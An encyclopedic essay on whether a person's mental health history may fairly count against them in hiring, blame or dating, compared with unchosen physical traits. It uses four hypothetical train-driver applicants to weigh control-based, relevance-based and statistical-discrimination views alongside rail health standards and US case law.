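# Judging people by mental health history and by unchosen physical traits

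## What is being compared, and what it means to judge someone

A person's mental health history consists of any mental disorders they have or once had, and any treatment for them. It is separate from how they feel or behave today. Someone who was hospitalised for a month with severe depression at twenty still has that history at fifty, even if the depression never returned. An unchosen physical trait is a bodily feature that a person did not choose and cannot easily change, such as skin colour, height, a birthmark or blindness. Employers, insurers, landlords and possible partners sometimes treat people worse because of either.

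Many people think it wrong to hold someone's race, height or face against them, usually because nobody chooses these things. Mental illness seems mostly unchosen too, so the same reason ought to protect people who have had it. Everyday lists of wrongful discrimination tend to group the two together; the list that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* has physical and mental disabilities in a single item. But a history of mental illness, unlike a birthmark, is a fact about the mind that a person reasons and acts with. Does that difference justify treating the two differently, and if so, in which decisions?

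The answer affects many people. Australia's *National Standard for Health Assessment of Rail Safety Workers* (National Transport Commission, 2024) puts the share of adults with substantial anxiety or depression at up to 10 per cent. The share who have ever had such a condition must be higher.

In an invented example, four people apply to drive trains. Ana had a psychiatric hospital stay six years ago and has been well since. Ben is too short to reach the controls of the present cab. Carl has three speeding convictions, all from driving his car. Dora has a large birthmark on her face. They are otherwise equally good candidates, and the railway rejects each of them for the fact given here.

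### Three things called judging

Ana might say that the railway, her neighbours, and a man who lost interest when she mentioned the hospital have all judged her. These are three different activities, and a good reason in one can be worthless in another.

Her neighbours are appraising her morally, either by forming a view of her character or by blaming her for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes blame as a response to a moral agent's wrong or otherwise objectionable actions, attitudes or character. Many philosophers hold that blame also implies responsibility, which is more than having caused something. A person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has caused it but may not be to blame. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* roughly defines judging someone morally responsible as crediting them with certain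 powers and capacities and seeing their behaviour as coming, in the right way, from their use of those powers. These judgments also depend heavily on what the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) called the quality of a person's will, meaning the goodwill, indifference or malevolence towards others that their actions reflect. The same injury provokes far more resentment when it comes from contempt than from an accident.

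A hospital stay is not an action, an attitude or a character trait. So anyone who blames Ana must be blaming her for something else, perhaps for bringing the illness on herself, neglecting her treatment, or being weak. Each of those accusations would need its own evidence.

The railway, by contrast, is selecting by prediction. Employers, licensing bodies and insurers also choose among people by what they expect them to do or undergo, as does a court that detains someone as dangerous. None of this requires blame. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart distinguished grading from blaming in 1961. A professor who admits in a reference letter that a young philosopher writes badly is grading the student, much as a shopper grades apples, and isn't blaming anyone. In the same way, a railway can turn Ben down without thinking less of him. But the shopper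 assesses the apple as it is now, whereas the railway is making a prediction about the next twenty years, which may be wrong. Passengers may die if it wrongly accepts a driver, and a capable person loses a livelihood if it wrongly rejects one.

The man who lost interest was making the kind of private choice people make about friends, partners and guests. The law mostly stays out of such choices, but several philosophers think they are still open to moral judgement. Sophia Moreau, whose book on wrongful discrimination Beeghly discusses in *Discrimination and the Value of Lived Experience*, accepts that the state should not interfere in whom people date or invite to a party. But she thinks a person who uses this freedom to treat others as less than equals still shows a moral failing. *No Fats, Femmes, or Asians*, a paper named after a line common in gay dating profiles, argues that ruling out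 a whole race of partners is wrong because it overgeneralises and so disrespects people's individuality. Neither argument obliges anyone to go on a date with Ana, but both make it fair to ask whether refusing her for that reason alone was decent.

Dora's birthmark shows how different the three activities can be. Nobody could sensibly blame her for it, and it predicts nothing about her driving. But someone might decline to date her because of it, and people disagree about whether doing so is a fault.

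### Diagnosis, symptom and conduct

People discussing "mental illness" in hiring often fail to distinguish between past diagnoses, present symptoms and conduct. A diagnosis is a clinician's finding that a person had a disorder. A symptom is something the person experiences now, such as slowed reactions, panic or hallucinations. Conduct is what someone does, such as passing a red signal or turning up for every shift on time. Any of these can occur without the others. Ana has a past illness but no symptoms. A driver who has never seen a doctor may have panic attacks every week, and Carl's speeding can be explained without a disorder.

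The Australian rail rules use symptoms, conduct and diagnosis. Workers in safety-critical jobs fill in the K10, a questionnaire that measures symptoms with ten questions about how often in the past four weeks they felt, for example, hopeless or too restless to sit still. A worker who scores 30 or more out of 50 must stop safety-critical work, at least temporarily. When someone has raised a concern about a particular worker, the examining doctor can also use workplace reports, which deal largely with conduct. The National Transport Commission instructs doctors to look at the pattern of illness, the likely impairments and their severity "rather than the diagnosis per se".

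Psychiatric history can still matter, however. A worker does not count as unconditionally fit for duty if the doctor believes a previous condition carries a significant risk of relapse. The worker may still be fit "subject to review", which normally means a check at least once a year on whether the condition is well controlled, whether the worker keeps to treatment and understands how the condition could affect safe working, and whether medication is causing problems. After many years of good control, a specialist can advise fewer checks. So in Australia, Ana's hospital stay would not exclude her by itself, but she could be asked questions that Dora would not.

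The commission acknowledges that there are no rail-specific data on psychiatric illness and accidents. To support this caution, it extrapolates from roads, where some studies found a higher crash risk among drivers with a psychiatric illness. As the commission describes them, those findings concern people who currently have an illness. Ana had one but has been well for six years, and it's not obvious how much of the added risk, if any, applies to her.

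Moral appraisal needs the same separation. King and May (2018) criticise what they call the Naïve view, that a mental disorder nearly always reduces a person's responsibility for what they do. They argue that mental illness affects behaviour in too many different ways for such a general rule to hold. Suppose Ana broke a shop window in the week before she went into hospital. To decide whether she deserves blame, one would need to know not only her diagnosis but also how the illness was affecting her at the time and whether that contributed to her breaking the window.

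### Control over the start and control over the course

"She didn't choose it" is also less precise than it sounds, because it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of control. Onset control is control over whether a condition begins, and offset control is control over whether it continues or how well the person manages it. People often have one without the other. Someone with type 1 diabetes had no control over getting it but can do a lot to manage it with insulin. A skier who breaks a leg in a reckless jump could have avoided the injury but can do little to make the bone heal faster.

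Dora and Ben have almost no control of either kind. Ana's control depends on which illness she had, what triggered it, and whether she can get treatment that works for her. She may have had no influence over falling ill but still have some over staying well.

Offset control applies to an illness but not to the history of having had one. However carefully Ana looks after herself, she can't change the fact that she was in hospital six years ago. Similarly, Carl can stop speeding tomorrow but can't undo his convictions. Any difference between them must lie in how each record came about.

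### Discrimination without the accusation

In everyday speech, calling something discrimination accuses someone of wrongdoing. Philosophers often use the word without implying wrongdoing. Under the generic definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act or policy is discriminatory against a person if and only if it disadvantages that person because of some trait they have. The disadvantage, the trait and the link between them each need some clarification.

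The disadvantage can be limited to a single decision. The railway disadvantaged Ben by refusing him this job, even if he finds a better-paid one the next week.

"Because of" does not require hostility. On one common reading, the trait only has to be among the decision-maker's reasons, even if it was not the main one, and the belief about the trait can be mistaken. A manager who rejects an applicant over a breakdown she never had still discriminates against her, whether he misunderstood something she told him or guessed from a gap in her employment record. Other philosophers read "because of" causally, so that a trait can explain a disadvantage without anyone having thought about it. Their reading includes indirect discrimination, in which a rule disadvantages a group more than others without mentioning it. The encyclopedia's example is an employer who fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches,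 so that far more women than men lose their jobs. A minimum height for train drivers, like one that would exclude Ben, would probably have a similar effect.

"Some trait" is the most contested part. Some philosophers would limit it to traits that people cannot help, others to traits that shape a person's treatment across many areas of life. Without any limit, it includes speeding convictions, which means the railway has discriminated against all four applicants, including Carl. That will sound odd to anyone who hears "discrimination" as an accusation. *But some groups are more equal than others* (2011) gives the example of a man who invites his four male friends to dinner, and none of his female friends, because he feels like a "boys' night". He selects by gender, and the women miss a free meal, but "discrimination" in the pejorative sense seems the wrong word. The paper therefore reserves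 the term for differential treatment that is morally wrong.

There is good reason not to follow it here. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson has warned that when people narrow the definition to fit their sense of what is wrong, they bring in moral assumptions without examining them. That would be a particular problem in Ana's case, because whether the railway wronged her is the point in dispute. In the neutral sense, "the railway discriminated against Ana" describes what the railway did and on what ground, but leaves open whether it was entitled to do it.

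### Where the four applicants differ

With these distinctions in hand, the applicants line up roughly as follows.

| Applicant | Trait | Chosen? | Bears on driving a train? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Psychiatric hospital stay six years ago, well since | Disputed: she may have had no control over falling ill and some over staying well | Disputed: it depends on the risk of relapse |
| Ben | Too short to reach the controls | No | Yes, in the present cab |
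| Carl | Three speeding convictions | Yes | Plausibly |
| Dora | Large facial birthmark | No | No |

Ben and Dora both have unchosen physical traits, but they have opposite answers in the last column. Saying that a mental health history is "like" a physical trait therefore means very little unless we know which trait, and for what purpose.

Even the cells that look secure depend on people's decisions. Ben's "yes" applies to the present cab, whose dimensions engineers chose. iTeh Standards' *Railway applications* describes a European standard that bases the layout of a driver's cab on human body measurements, so whether Ben can reach the controls depends partly on whose bodies the designers had in mind. An adjustable seat might change his "yes" to a "no". A change to a job, test or rule that lets a disabled person meet its real demands is called an accommodation, and the same idea applies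 to Ben.

Carl's "plausibly" is weaker than it looks. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires railroads to check applicants' driving records before certifying them to drive trains, but railroads may count only drink- or drug-driving offences and refusals to be tested for them, and only from the previous 36 months. They could not count his speeding convictions. A drink-driving conviction leads first to an evaluation for an active substance abuse disorder. If the evaluator finds none, the railroad must disregard the conviction, though it may have to require aftercare or follow-up testing. American regulators thus treat this past conduct mainly as a reason to check for a present condition.

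Four views compete over what makes it permissible or wrong to hold such traits against people:

- Only what people control may count against them, an idea that lawyers discuss under the name of immutability.
- A trait may count when it bears on the decision at hand, even, on some versions, when the evidence is only an average for the person's group, which is known as statistical discrimination.
- The wrong lies in what the treatment does to people or conveys about them: harm, disrespect or a lower standing in society.
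- Choices and motives are the proper basis for judging people, so what matters is the quality of will behind what they did.

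## The view that only what people control may count against them

People who defend someone with an illness or a birthmark often say that she couldn't help it. As a general rule, this becomes the control view: a trait may count against a person only if that person had some control over having it. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is unfair for a person to be worse off because of something they could not control.
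2. To hold a trait against a person is to make them worse off because of that trait.
3. So it is unfair to hold a trait against a person who could not control having it.
4. A person who could control having the trait has no complaint of this kind, and it is fair to let them bear the cost.

Step 3 follows from the two premises before it. Step 4 doesn't follow from the earlier steps, so someone could consistently hold that bad luck must never count while leaving open which choices may. But most people who appeal to control seem to want step 4 as well, because it separates Carl, with his speeding convictions, from Dora, with her birthmark. The legal scholar Jessica Clarke argues in *Against Immutability* (2015) that control can matter only if discrimination is at least somewhat easier to justify when a person is more responsible for the trait.

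### Why bad luck should not count

Suppose Ana has a twin sister who grew up in the same house and lived much as Ana did, but only Ana fell ill. If the railway hires the sister and rejects Ana, neither of them did anything to cause the difference between their lives. The illness has also already put Ana in hospital, and the rejection makes her suffer for it a second time.

Luck egalitarians build a theory of justice on this view. Much of their vocabulary comes from Ronald Dworkin, who in 1981 distinguished option luck, which is how people's deliberate gambles turn out, from brute luck, such as being hit by a falling meteorite. In 1989 G. A. Cohen argued that egalitarians should aim to remove disadvantages that the sufferer is not responsible for. The same year, Richard Arneson argued that people should have equal opportunities for a good life, so that any remaining inequality would come from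 their own choices.

Dworkin held people responsible for tastes they are glad to have, even if they never chose them, and Cohen did not. This disagreement matters less for mental illness, because Dworkin counted a craving that a person wishes to be rid of as a handicap. Presumably he would therefore have considered an unwanted depression bad luck, as Cohen would.

American judges have reasoned in a similar way. Sharron Frontiero, an Air Force lieutenant, applied for a housing allowance and medical benefits for her husband. A serviceman got these for his wife automatically, but a servicewoman had to prove that her husband depended on her for more than half of his support. Eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Frontiero in *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973). Four of them, in an opinion by Justice William Brennan, wrote that sex is "an immutable characteristic determined solely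 by the accident of birth", and that special burdens on one sex seem to violate the principle that "legal burdens should bear some relationship to individual responsibility". They took that principle from a 1972 case about children who could not collect death benefits for their father because he had not been married to their mother, a circumstance for which no child is responsible.

The four justices relied on more than lack of control, however. In the next sentence they distinguished sex from intelligence and physical disability, which people mostly don't choose either, on the ground that sex often has no bearing on what a person can do.

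### Two verdicts on Ana

Under the control view, the answer is clear for Dora and Carl, but for Ana it depends on whether she could have foreseen or prevented her illness. If she could do neither, her case is like Dora's, and the railway may not count the illness against her. But suppose she had been taking a drug that worked, stopped against her doctor's advice because she was tired of it, and was in hospital three weeks later. Her case would then be more like Carl's.

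How far she moves depends on which kind of control matters. *But some groups are more equal than others*, by the philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen, contrasts two people with disabilities. A reckless driver crashes and ends up with an incurable disability. Another man is disabled in an accident that wasn't his fault, but he can still accept a therapy that would cure him. Anyone who cares about onset control will hold the disability against only the driver, while anyone who cares about offset control will hold it against only the man who could be cured. Lawyers sometimes use "immutable" in yet another sense, to mean only that a person can't change the trait now. That sense doesn't distinguish Ana from Carl, since neither can erase the past.

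People's control over mental illness varies a great deal between disorders and between individuals, so on this view, whether Ana's mental health history may count against her depends on her biography rather than her diagnosis. Thomsen sees a more general problem: people can acquire almost any trait involuntarily, so a rule based on how they acquired their traits would produce a different list of protected traits for each person, not one list for everyone.

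That has unpleasant consequences in a job interview. The railway would need to know how Ana fell ill, which could mean asking about drug use, a bereavement, or the appointments she missed. Clarke takes up the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's complaint that luck egalitarians make people who claim a benefit submit to others' judgements of how they should have used their opportunities. Clarke adds that the process rewards a show of helplessness. People claiming disability benefits, for instance, have to play down their abilities and their hopes of working again. Ana would be in a worse position, because she would have to say that she had no control over falling ill to be protected by the control view, but also that she can control whether she stays well to get the job.

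The view is also harsh to people whose own choices caused their problems. In Anderson's example, a pure luck egalitarian would leave an uninsured driver without emergency care after a crash that was his own fault, which few people would accept. The same reasoning would let employers hold a breakdown against someone for the rest of her working life if it resulted from her decision to stop taking medication at twenty-two.

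### Chosen traits that deserve protection and unchosen traits that count

The control view gives some wrong answers even with full knowledge of everyone's biography. Religion is the usual example. Thomsen imagines a woman who has freely converted from one religion to another and who says, plausibly, that she could change again. She controls her religion in every sense discussed so far, so by step 4 an employer could fairly let her bear the consequences of it. Yet firing her for her faith looks like a clear case of wrongful discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of marital status, which is also usually a matter of choice.

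A defender could deny that the convert controls what she believes. But as Thomsen observes, on so strict a notion of responsibility people would be responsible for very few of their traits, and Carl might well not be responsible for his speeding. The legal scholar Kenji Yoshino, whom Clarke quotes, makes a comparison that is harder to answer. Jews can generally change or conceal their religion, while black people generally can't change or conceal their race, but nobody should conclude that antisemitic laws are more legitimate than racist ones.

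Cases in the other direction are a bigger problem for the argument because they threaten step 3, its central step. An airline does not wrong a blind woman by refusing to hire her to fly passenger jets, though she did not choose her blindness and can't change it. A university may reject a student for low ability, though nobody chooses that either. Thomsen borrows two milder examples from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer: a school may prefer a teacher whose accent the pupils can follow easily, and a baseball team may want a left-handed pitcher. Ben, who can't reach the controls of the cab, is a similar case.

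Premise 1 may still be true. It may be unfair that some people are blind and lose careers because of it. But who has to put that unfairness right, and how, are separate questions. Luck egalitarians wrote mainly about how a society should distribute its goods, and they can say that society owes the blind applicant support or compensation without saying that the airline must hire her as a pilot. The control argument needs the further claim that the airline may not count her blindness against her, and that claim doesn't follow from premise 1.

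The obvious fix is to say that unchosen traits may not count unless they are relevant to the job. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely thought that this abandoned the theory about immutability, because relevance would then decide the matter. Clarke agrees that immutability then makes no difference, unless it somehow makes irrelevant traits more suspect.

### Traits nobody should have to give up

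American judges tried to fix this view in a different way. In 1989, a federal appeals court ruled on the case of Perry Watkins, a soldier whom the army had refused to re-enlist because he was gay. Judge William Norris, writing separately from the majority, argued that the test was whether a trait was so much a part of who people were that it would be "abhorrent" for the state to punish them for keeping it, even if they could physically change it. He said racial discrimination would not become acceptable if doctors invented a cheap and painless way to change skin colour.

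Many courts have since combined the old idea with the new one, so that a trait qualifies if people cannot change it or should not have to. Clarke calls this "revised immutability". It works well for the convert, who could give up her religion but shouldn't have to.

The test fits Ana badly. Many people with depression or psychosis would gladly take a cheap and painless cure, and would not feel insulted if a doctor offered one. Clarke regards this as a general defect of the test. It covers people who take pride in a trait but leaves out those who feel shame or regret about it, who are often the ones stigma hurts most. She cites the 1989 debate in Congress over the Americans with Disabilities Act. Senator Jesse Helms objected that the bill would stop employers from setting moral standards by asking applicants whether they had HIV. Senator Edward Kennedy answered by submitting a statement that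 called for understanding and compassion. His side won, and he did not need to show that the virus was central to anyone's identity.

Activists in the Mad Pride movement treat madness as an identity to be proud of. On the revised test, an activist who is proud of her bipolar disorder would have a better claim than a man who hates his, even if the same employer rejected both out of the same prejudice.

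Under the other half of the test, Ana could argue that she can't change her history, but Carl could say the same about his convictions. To tell them apart, a court would have to ask which of them was to blame for their record, and that would mean examining Ana's biography again.

Clarke also objects that talk of identity hides moral judgements judges have already made. Norris himself wrote that nobody could seriously argue for giving burglars special protection. He was surely right, but because burglary is wrong, not because it matters too little to burglars. When the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), it called sexual orientation "both a normal expression of human sexuality and immutable". Clarke thinks that argument depends on the word "normal", meaning not pathological. The psychologists' brief that the Court cited also stressed that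 homosexuality implies no impairment in judgment, stability or reliability.

Ana can't use this argument. An illness is pathological by definition, and the railway wants to know specifically about her judgment, stability and reliability. Gay litigants succeeded partly by showing that they did not belong in her category. The hidden moralising could also divide people with mental illnesses. A judge who sympathised with a soldier's post-traumatic stress and despised an addict's relapse could call only the soldier innocent, without ever explaining why.

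If Ana's lawyer also claimed that the illness was fundamental to who she is, that would help the railway's case. A fundamental trait sounds permanent, and the railway's whole worry is that the illness will come back. Clarke makes the same objection to calling criminal records central to someone's personality, because it supports employers who think that an offender will always offend.

The limits of such protection are also unclear. Clarke lists risk-taking, aggression, addiction and poor impulse control among the aspects of personality that lead to behaviour employers must regulate. Several psychiatric diagnoses overlap with these, so a rule that protected whatever is fundamental to personality would cover much conduct that no railway could tolerate.

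Worry about where to stop has already kept people with mental illness from getting special constitutional protection. The city of Cleburne, Texas, refused a permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities. It relied on a zoning rule that, as *Cleburne and the Pursuit of Equal Protection for Individuals With Mental Disorders* recounts, required special permits for hospitals for "the insane or feeble-minded" and for addicts. In *City of Cleburne, Tex. v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the refusal but declined to give people with intellectual disabilities special protection. The Court wrote that if it did, it would be hard to find a principled way to refuse other groups with "perhaps immutable disabilities", and it named the mentally ill among them.

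Even a successful claim might win Ana little. Clarke argues that rights based on identity tend to be rights to be left alone. They may stop an employer from punishing people for who they are, but they don't readily oblige the employer to change anything. A driver recovering from a breakdown may need accommodations, such as different shifts or time off for appointments.

Her last objection is weaker here. She warns that opponents can claim their own convictions are just as fundamental, as religious objectors to same-sex marriage have done. A religious employer who regards drunkenness as a sin might argue this way about alcohol addiction, but few people object to depression on grounds of conscience.

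Clarke would rather drop the question of control and gradually extend the law to biases that keep people out of work across many employers. People would not have to prove that they were not to blame for a condition, or that they were proud of it. Elizabeth Weeks Leonard, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, notes that this approach could cover alcoholism or cancer caused by smoking.

### What defenders of the revised test say

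Defenders of the revised test argue partly that the old test is worse. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones for gender transition. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued that transgender people should not get special constitutional protection, partly because nobody can definitively identify the trait at birth and because some people later detransition. Khalilzadeh (2026) replies with a version of the convert example in *Deconstructing Justice Barrett’s Skrmetti Concurrence on Transgender Rights*. By Barrett's standard, a law that penalised only adults who had converted to Judaism would escape close scrutiny, since nobody could have identified them at birth.

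This is a good reply to Barrett, and it matters for mental illness too. No doctor can tell at birth that someone will have a breakdown in her twenties, so a rule limited to traits fixed at birth would not cover Ana, however blameless she was. Khalilzadeh also argues that a trait doesn't become a matter of choice because some people stop having it. Likewise, Ana's recovery is no evidence that she chose to be ill. But neither point addresses the difficulty that most people with a mental illness don't regard it as something they should be free to keep.

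The Congressional Research Service reports that federal appeals courts disagree about how closely to examine laws that classify people by transgender status, and that the Supreme Court left the question open again in *B.P.J.*, its 2026 decision on transgender athletes. Justice Clarence Thomas would have settled it. He wrote separately that transgender status calls for no heightened scrutiny, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows state laws regulating transgender athletes*.

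American workers with a mental illness depend mainly on the Americans with Disabilities Act for legal protection, and Congress did not generally require people to be blameless for their condition to qualify. Clarke points out that the law protects people with heart disease even though their own behaviour may have contributed to it.

### Lack of control as one reason among several

A more modest version of the control view avoids most of these objections. On this version, lack of control is a *pro tanto* reason not to hold a trait against someone, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it. The airline then has some reason not to reject the blind applicant, but the passengers' lives matter far more. Thomsen is undecided about whether this reply succeeds.

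American constitutional law already works somewhat like this. As Clarke explains, the Supreme Court has never held that immutability is either necessary or sufficient for special protection. It gives that protection to noncitizens, who can sometimes naturalise, but it let a state force police officers to retire at fifty, though nobody controls their age. In *Plyler v. Doe* (1982) it struck down a Texas law that kept undocumented children out of public schools. The justices did not treat these children as a specially protected class, but they gave weight to how little control the children had over their legal status.

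To see whether lack of control matters apart from relevance, we can compare Dora with a fifth applicant, Ed, who has a large tattoo on his face that he chose at nineteen. If the tattoo matters as little to driving a train as her birthmark does, the railway has no good reason to reject either of them. But if it rejects both, many people will feel that Dora has the worse grievance. If they are right, control makes some difference. Clarke gives a reason to keep that difference small. Accepting penalties for irrelevant traits because people could change them allows the powerful to demand conformity for its own sake.

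When a trait is relevant, a person's lack of control over it may matter less to the decision itself than to how much effort the employer should make before saying no. Ben can fairly ask the railway to look into an adjustable seat, and Ana can fairly ask for a proper medical assessment instead of a form letter. On the modest version of the view, Ana would lose one argument if it turned out that she did stop taking her medication, but her case wouldn't fail. Her hospital stay would still be as irrelevant as Ed's tattoo if it had no bearing on her driving today.

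## The view that a trait may count when it bears on the decision

A train driver has to reach the controls, so the railway may turn Ben down for being too short if the cab can't be adapted. People who hold the relevance view think all selection should work like this. They think whoever awards a job, a university place or a licence owes applicants a decision based on what the task requires, whether or not the applicants chose their traits.

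The view has several advantages. Passengers need a driver who can stop the train, even when an applicant's inability to do so is pure bad luck. Applicants can fairly ask for a reason they could accept even if it disappoints them. Being unable to reach the brake is such a reason, unlike having a birthmark. The view also gives the right answers about the blind pilot and the religious convert, whose cases were problems for the control view. And it spares Ana some of the inquiry into her past. The railway would need to know how likely she is to fall ill again, which may well involve asking about her medication, but it wouldn't have to decide whose fault the illness was.

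MacKay (2018), in *Immigrant Selection, Health Requirements, and Disability Discrimination*, gives the idea a more exact form. A luck egalitarian might call a trait morally arbitrary whenever nobody chose it. MacKay thinks it depends on who is deciding and for what purpose. An ordinary business has no reason to care about an applicant's faith, but a Baptist church looking for a pastor does. On his account, a decision-maker may treat someone worse for belonging to a socially salient group (one that affects how people deal with each other in many areas of life) if three conditions hold:

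1. The treatment is likely to advance one of the decision-maker's purposes significantly.
2. No less discriminatory means would do so without putting an undue burden on the decision-maker.
3. That purpose is more valuable than the purposes that the treatment frustrates.

A trucking company that refuses to hire a blind driver meets all three, according to MacKay. By the same reasoning, the railway may reject Ben if it can't adapt the cab. This reasoning doesn't justify rejecting Dora, because rejecting her serves no purpose. Where Ana's case falls between these two depends on the evidence. If she is no more likely than the other applicants to become ill at work, her history matters as little as Dora's birthmark. If she is much more likely to, and the illness would make her drive badly, her case is closer to Ben's, even if she was not to blame for her history.

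Acting on something irrelevant isn't always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an employer who chooses between applicants by flipping a coin. The result of the flip has no bearing on the job, but this seems fair if the applicants are equally good. So the relevance view is more plausible as a limit on which traits may count against people than as a requirement that every choice reflect merit.

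### Judging by the average

Ben's height rules him out directly, since nobody with his reach can work the present controls. Ana's hospital stay six years ago doesn't stop her from driving a train. The railway considers her history only as a proxy, a stand-in for something the railway can't observe, in this case the chance that she will relapse and make a mistake at work. Rejecting her because people with such a history do worse on average is statistical discrimination.

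*SFFA and the Wrong of Race-Based Statistical Discrimination*, a 2026 note in the Harvard Law Review, contrasts this with discrimination from taste. Two employers each hire a man over a woman. One dislikes having women on her staff. The other has no preference but has read that women take more leave on average, and she wants to recoup the cost of training.

Scholes (2014), in *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, describes an employer who has narrowed fifty applicants to twelve good ones and can interview only five. Two of the twelve smoke. The employer has read that non-smokers are more productive on average and drops both, even though either could be an excellent worker. This is legal where the law doesn't protect smokers.

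Scholes points out that employers can have a motive for such screening even when the averages are equal. People from one suburb might be as productive as everyone else on average but vary more, so a cautious employer avoids hiring them. An employer may also reject every graduate of an unfamiliar foreign college because she can't interpret that information. Ana could be rejected for either reason. A manager might accept that most people who have been in a psychiatric hospital do well at work and still fear the exceptions, or he might not know what a single stay six years ago means.

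The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended decisions by generalisation in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. Stein's review of the book, *Generalizing Disability* (2004), sets out Schauer's reasons. People who assess cases one by one each weigh the facts in their own way, so a formula is often more accurate, for instance at predicting which criminals will reoffend. General rules are also cheaper. A state could test whether each fifteen-year-old would drink responsibly, but the expense would be absurd. And people tend to see a rule as fair when officials apply it evenly to everyone.

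Schauer also doubted that anyone can do without generalisations. American airlines are not allowed to employ pilots over sixty-five, because age is a rough guide to eyesight, hearing and reflexes. An airline that tested each pilot's eyes instead would still be generalising, because it would be assuming that someone who sees well in a laboratory today will see well in a cockpit next month.

These are good replies to anyone who thinks averages have no place in hiring, but they don't justify every use of averages. Schauer rejected generalisations without statistical support, and he accepted that even sound ones must sometimes give way to justice.

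The argument from cost is weak in Ana's case. According to the Harvard note, the U.S. Supreme Court found in *Orr v. Orr* (1979) that Alabama had no reason to use a spouse's sex as a proxy for needing alimony, because the state's courts already held hearings on each couple's finances. Similarly, a railway that already sends every driver to a doctor can ask the doctor about Ana at little extra cost.

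Statistical discrimination can also produce the results that seem to justify it. Scholes cites a company in West Africa whose British managers expected little of newly promoted African staff and so removed responsibilities from their posts. The staff then had no chance to show that the managers were wrong. People with a mental illness might avoid treatment to keep it off their records, and become more ill as a result.

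Questions about a trait also put pressure on applicants. Scholes writes that a smoker who is asked about smoking on the application form can quit, lie, admit that he smokes, or refuse to answer. Ana has only the last three options, because she can't change the fact that she has been in hospital.

American courts have been much stricter about sex and race than about smoking. According to the legal scholar Sonja Starr (2023), the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let an accurate generalisation excuse otherwise illegal discrimination. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, it struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher drinking age for men, despite evidence linking men with drinking and driving. Starr argues that statistical discrimination is sometimes tolerated partly because of deference to technical experts and norms among economists.

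The Harvard note argues that an accurate generalisation about race is worse than one about smokers because race produces traits that matter only through the way society treats people, and using race as a proxy risks losing sight of that. This reason applies only partly to mental illness. Some disadvantages of a psychiatric history come from how other people treat the person, such as years out of work because nobody would hire them. But severe depression can slow someone's reactions even in a society with no prejudice. A ban on generalising from psychiatric histories would therefore need some other justification.

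### When the customers are prejudiced

Suppose a restaurant's customers are racist, and the owner will lose business if he hires a black waiter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case like this to show that acting on a trait can be discriminatory even when the trait is relevant to someone's goals. The railway could face similar cases. Passengers might threaten to take the bus after a newspaper reports Ana's hospital stay, or Dora might apply to sell tickets when some travellers would rather not look at her face. If whatever affects profit is relevant, the railway may reject both women under the relevance view.

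One reply is that only the task should count, and selling tickets doesn't require an unmarked face. American courts have roughly agreed. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), the airline argued that passengers preferred female flight attendants. A federal appeals court held that such preferences could matter only if the airline couldn't otherwise perform its primary function of transporting passengers safely. Still, employers can't ignore customers' reactions altogether, since a comedian has to make people laugh and a waiter has to avoid insulting customers.

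MacKay's third condition, which compares the value of the purposes on each side, may not rule out the restaurant's policy. When he applies it to churches and trucking companies, he counts the applicant's loss as only "the opportunity to work a particular job for a particular employer". A restaurant that would close without its racist customers could argue that its survival matters more than that. The comparison favors the waiter more if it includes what happens when every restaurant in town has the same kind of customers and the same policy, since the waiter then loses a whole line of work.

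The answer is simpler in Ana's case, because her passengers' fear that she will crash the train adds nothing to the medical evidence. If they are wrong, the railway would be treating their mistake as a fact about her. The danger is itself a reason to reject her if they are right, and the railway doesn't need to mention their fear.

That answer doesn't help Dora or the waiter, because distaste doesn't depend on a factual claim that anyone could check. Someone who thinks the employer must ignore the distaste must explain why some preferences shouldn't count even when they affect profit. The reason has to be what giving in to those preferences does to Dora and the waiter, or the attitude it shows towards them.

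### How much evidence a belief about someone needs

A manager who sees "psychiatric hospital" on Ana's form may immediately conclude that she is unstable. Some philosophers think that how much evidence he needs to justify this belief depends partly on moral considerations, such as what is at stake for her. They call this view moral encroachment.

Basu's *Radical Moral Encroachment* (2019) uses a restaurant meal to illustrate how stakes can affect the amount of evidence a person needs. If you merely dislike nuts, it's enough that the waiter is "pretty sure" there are none in the food. If your friend could die from eating one, the same answer is not enough for her.

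Basu's main example is set in a social club with about 500 guests, five of them black, and 50 staff, all of them black. Everyone follows the same dress code, so clothes don't show who works there. Agnes sees a black man standing near the coat check and concludes that he is on the staff. Of the 55 black people in the building, 50 are staff, so the chance that she is right is about 91 per cent. People believe that it will rain on weaker evidence. Yet Agnes seems to have done something wrong, and Basu argues that her belief isn't justified. Besides being mistaken, Agnes risks wronging the man, which on Basu's view she can do simply by holding the belief, before she acts on it.

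Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (2020), puts more weight on the consequences of a mistake. To accept a claim, in her sense, is to treat it as settled, stop looking for evidence, and leave the other possibilities out of one's plans. One way to test whether the evidence is good enough is to compare the best action given that evidence with the best action if one were certain of the claim. If they differ, the evidence isn't strong enough to accept it.

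The test is quite demanding in the railway case. If the manager were certain that Ana was unsafe, he should reject her. But he knows only about one hospital stay, so he may not assume she is unsafe and should probably send her to a doctor first.

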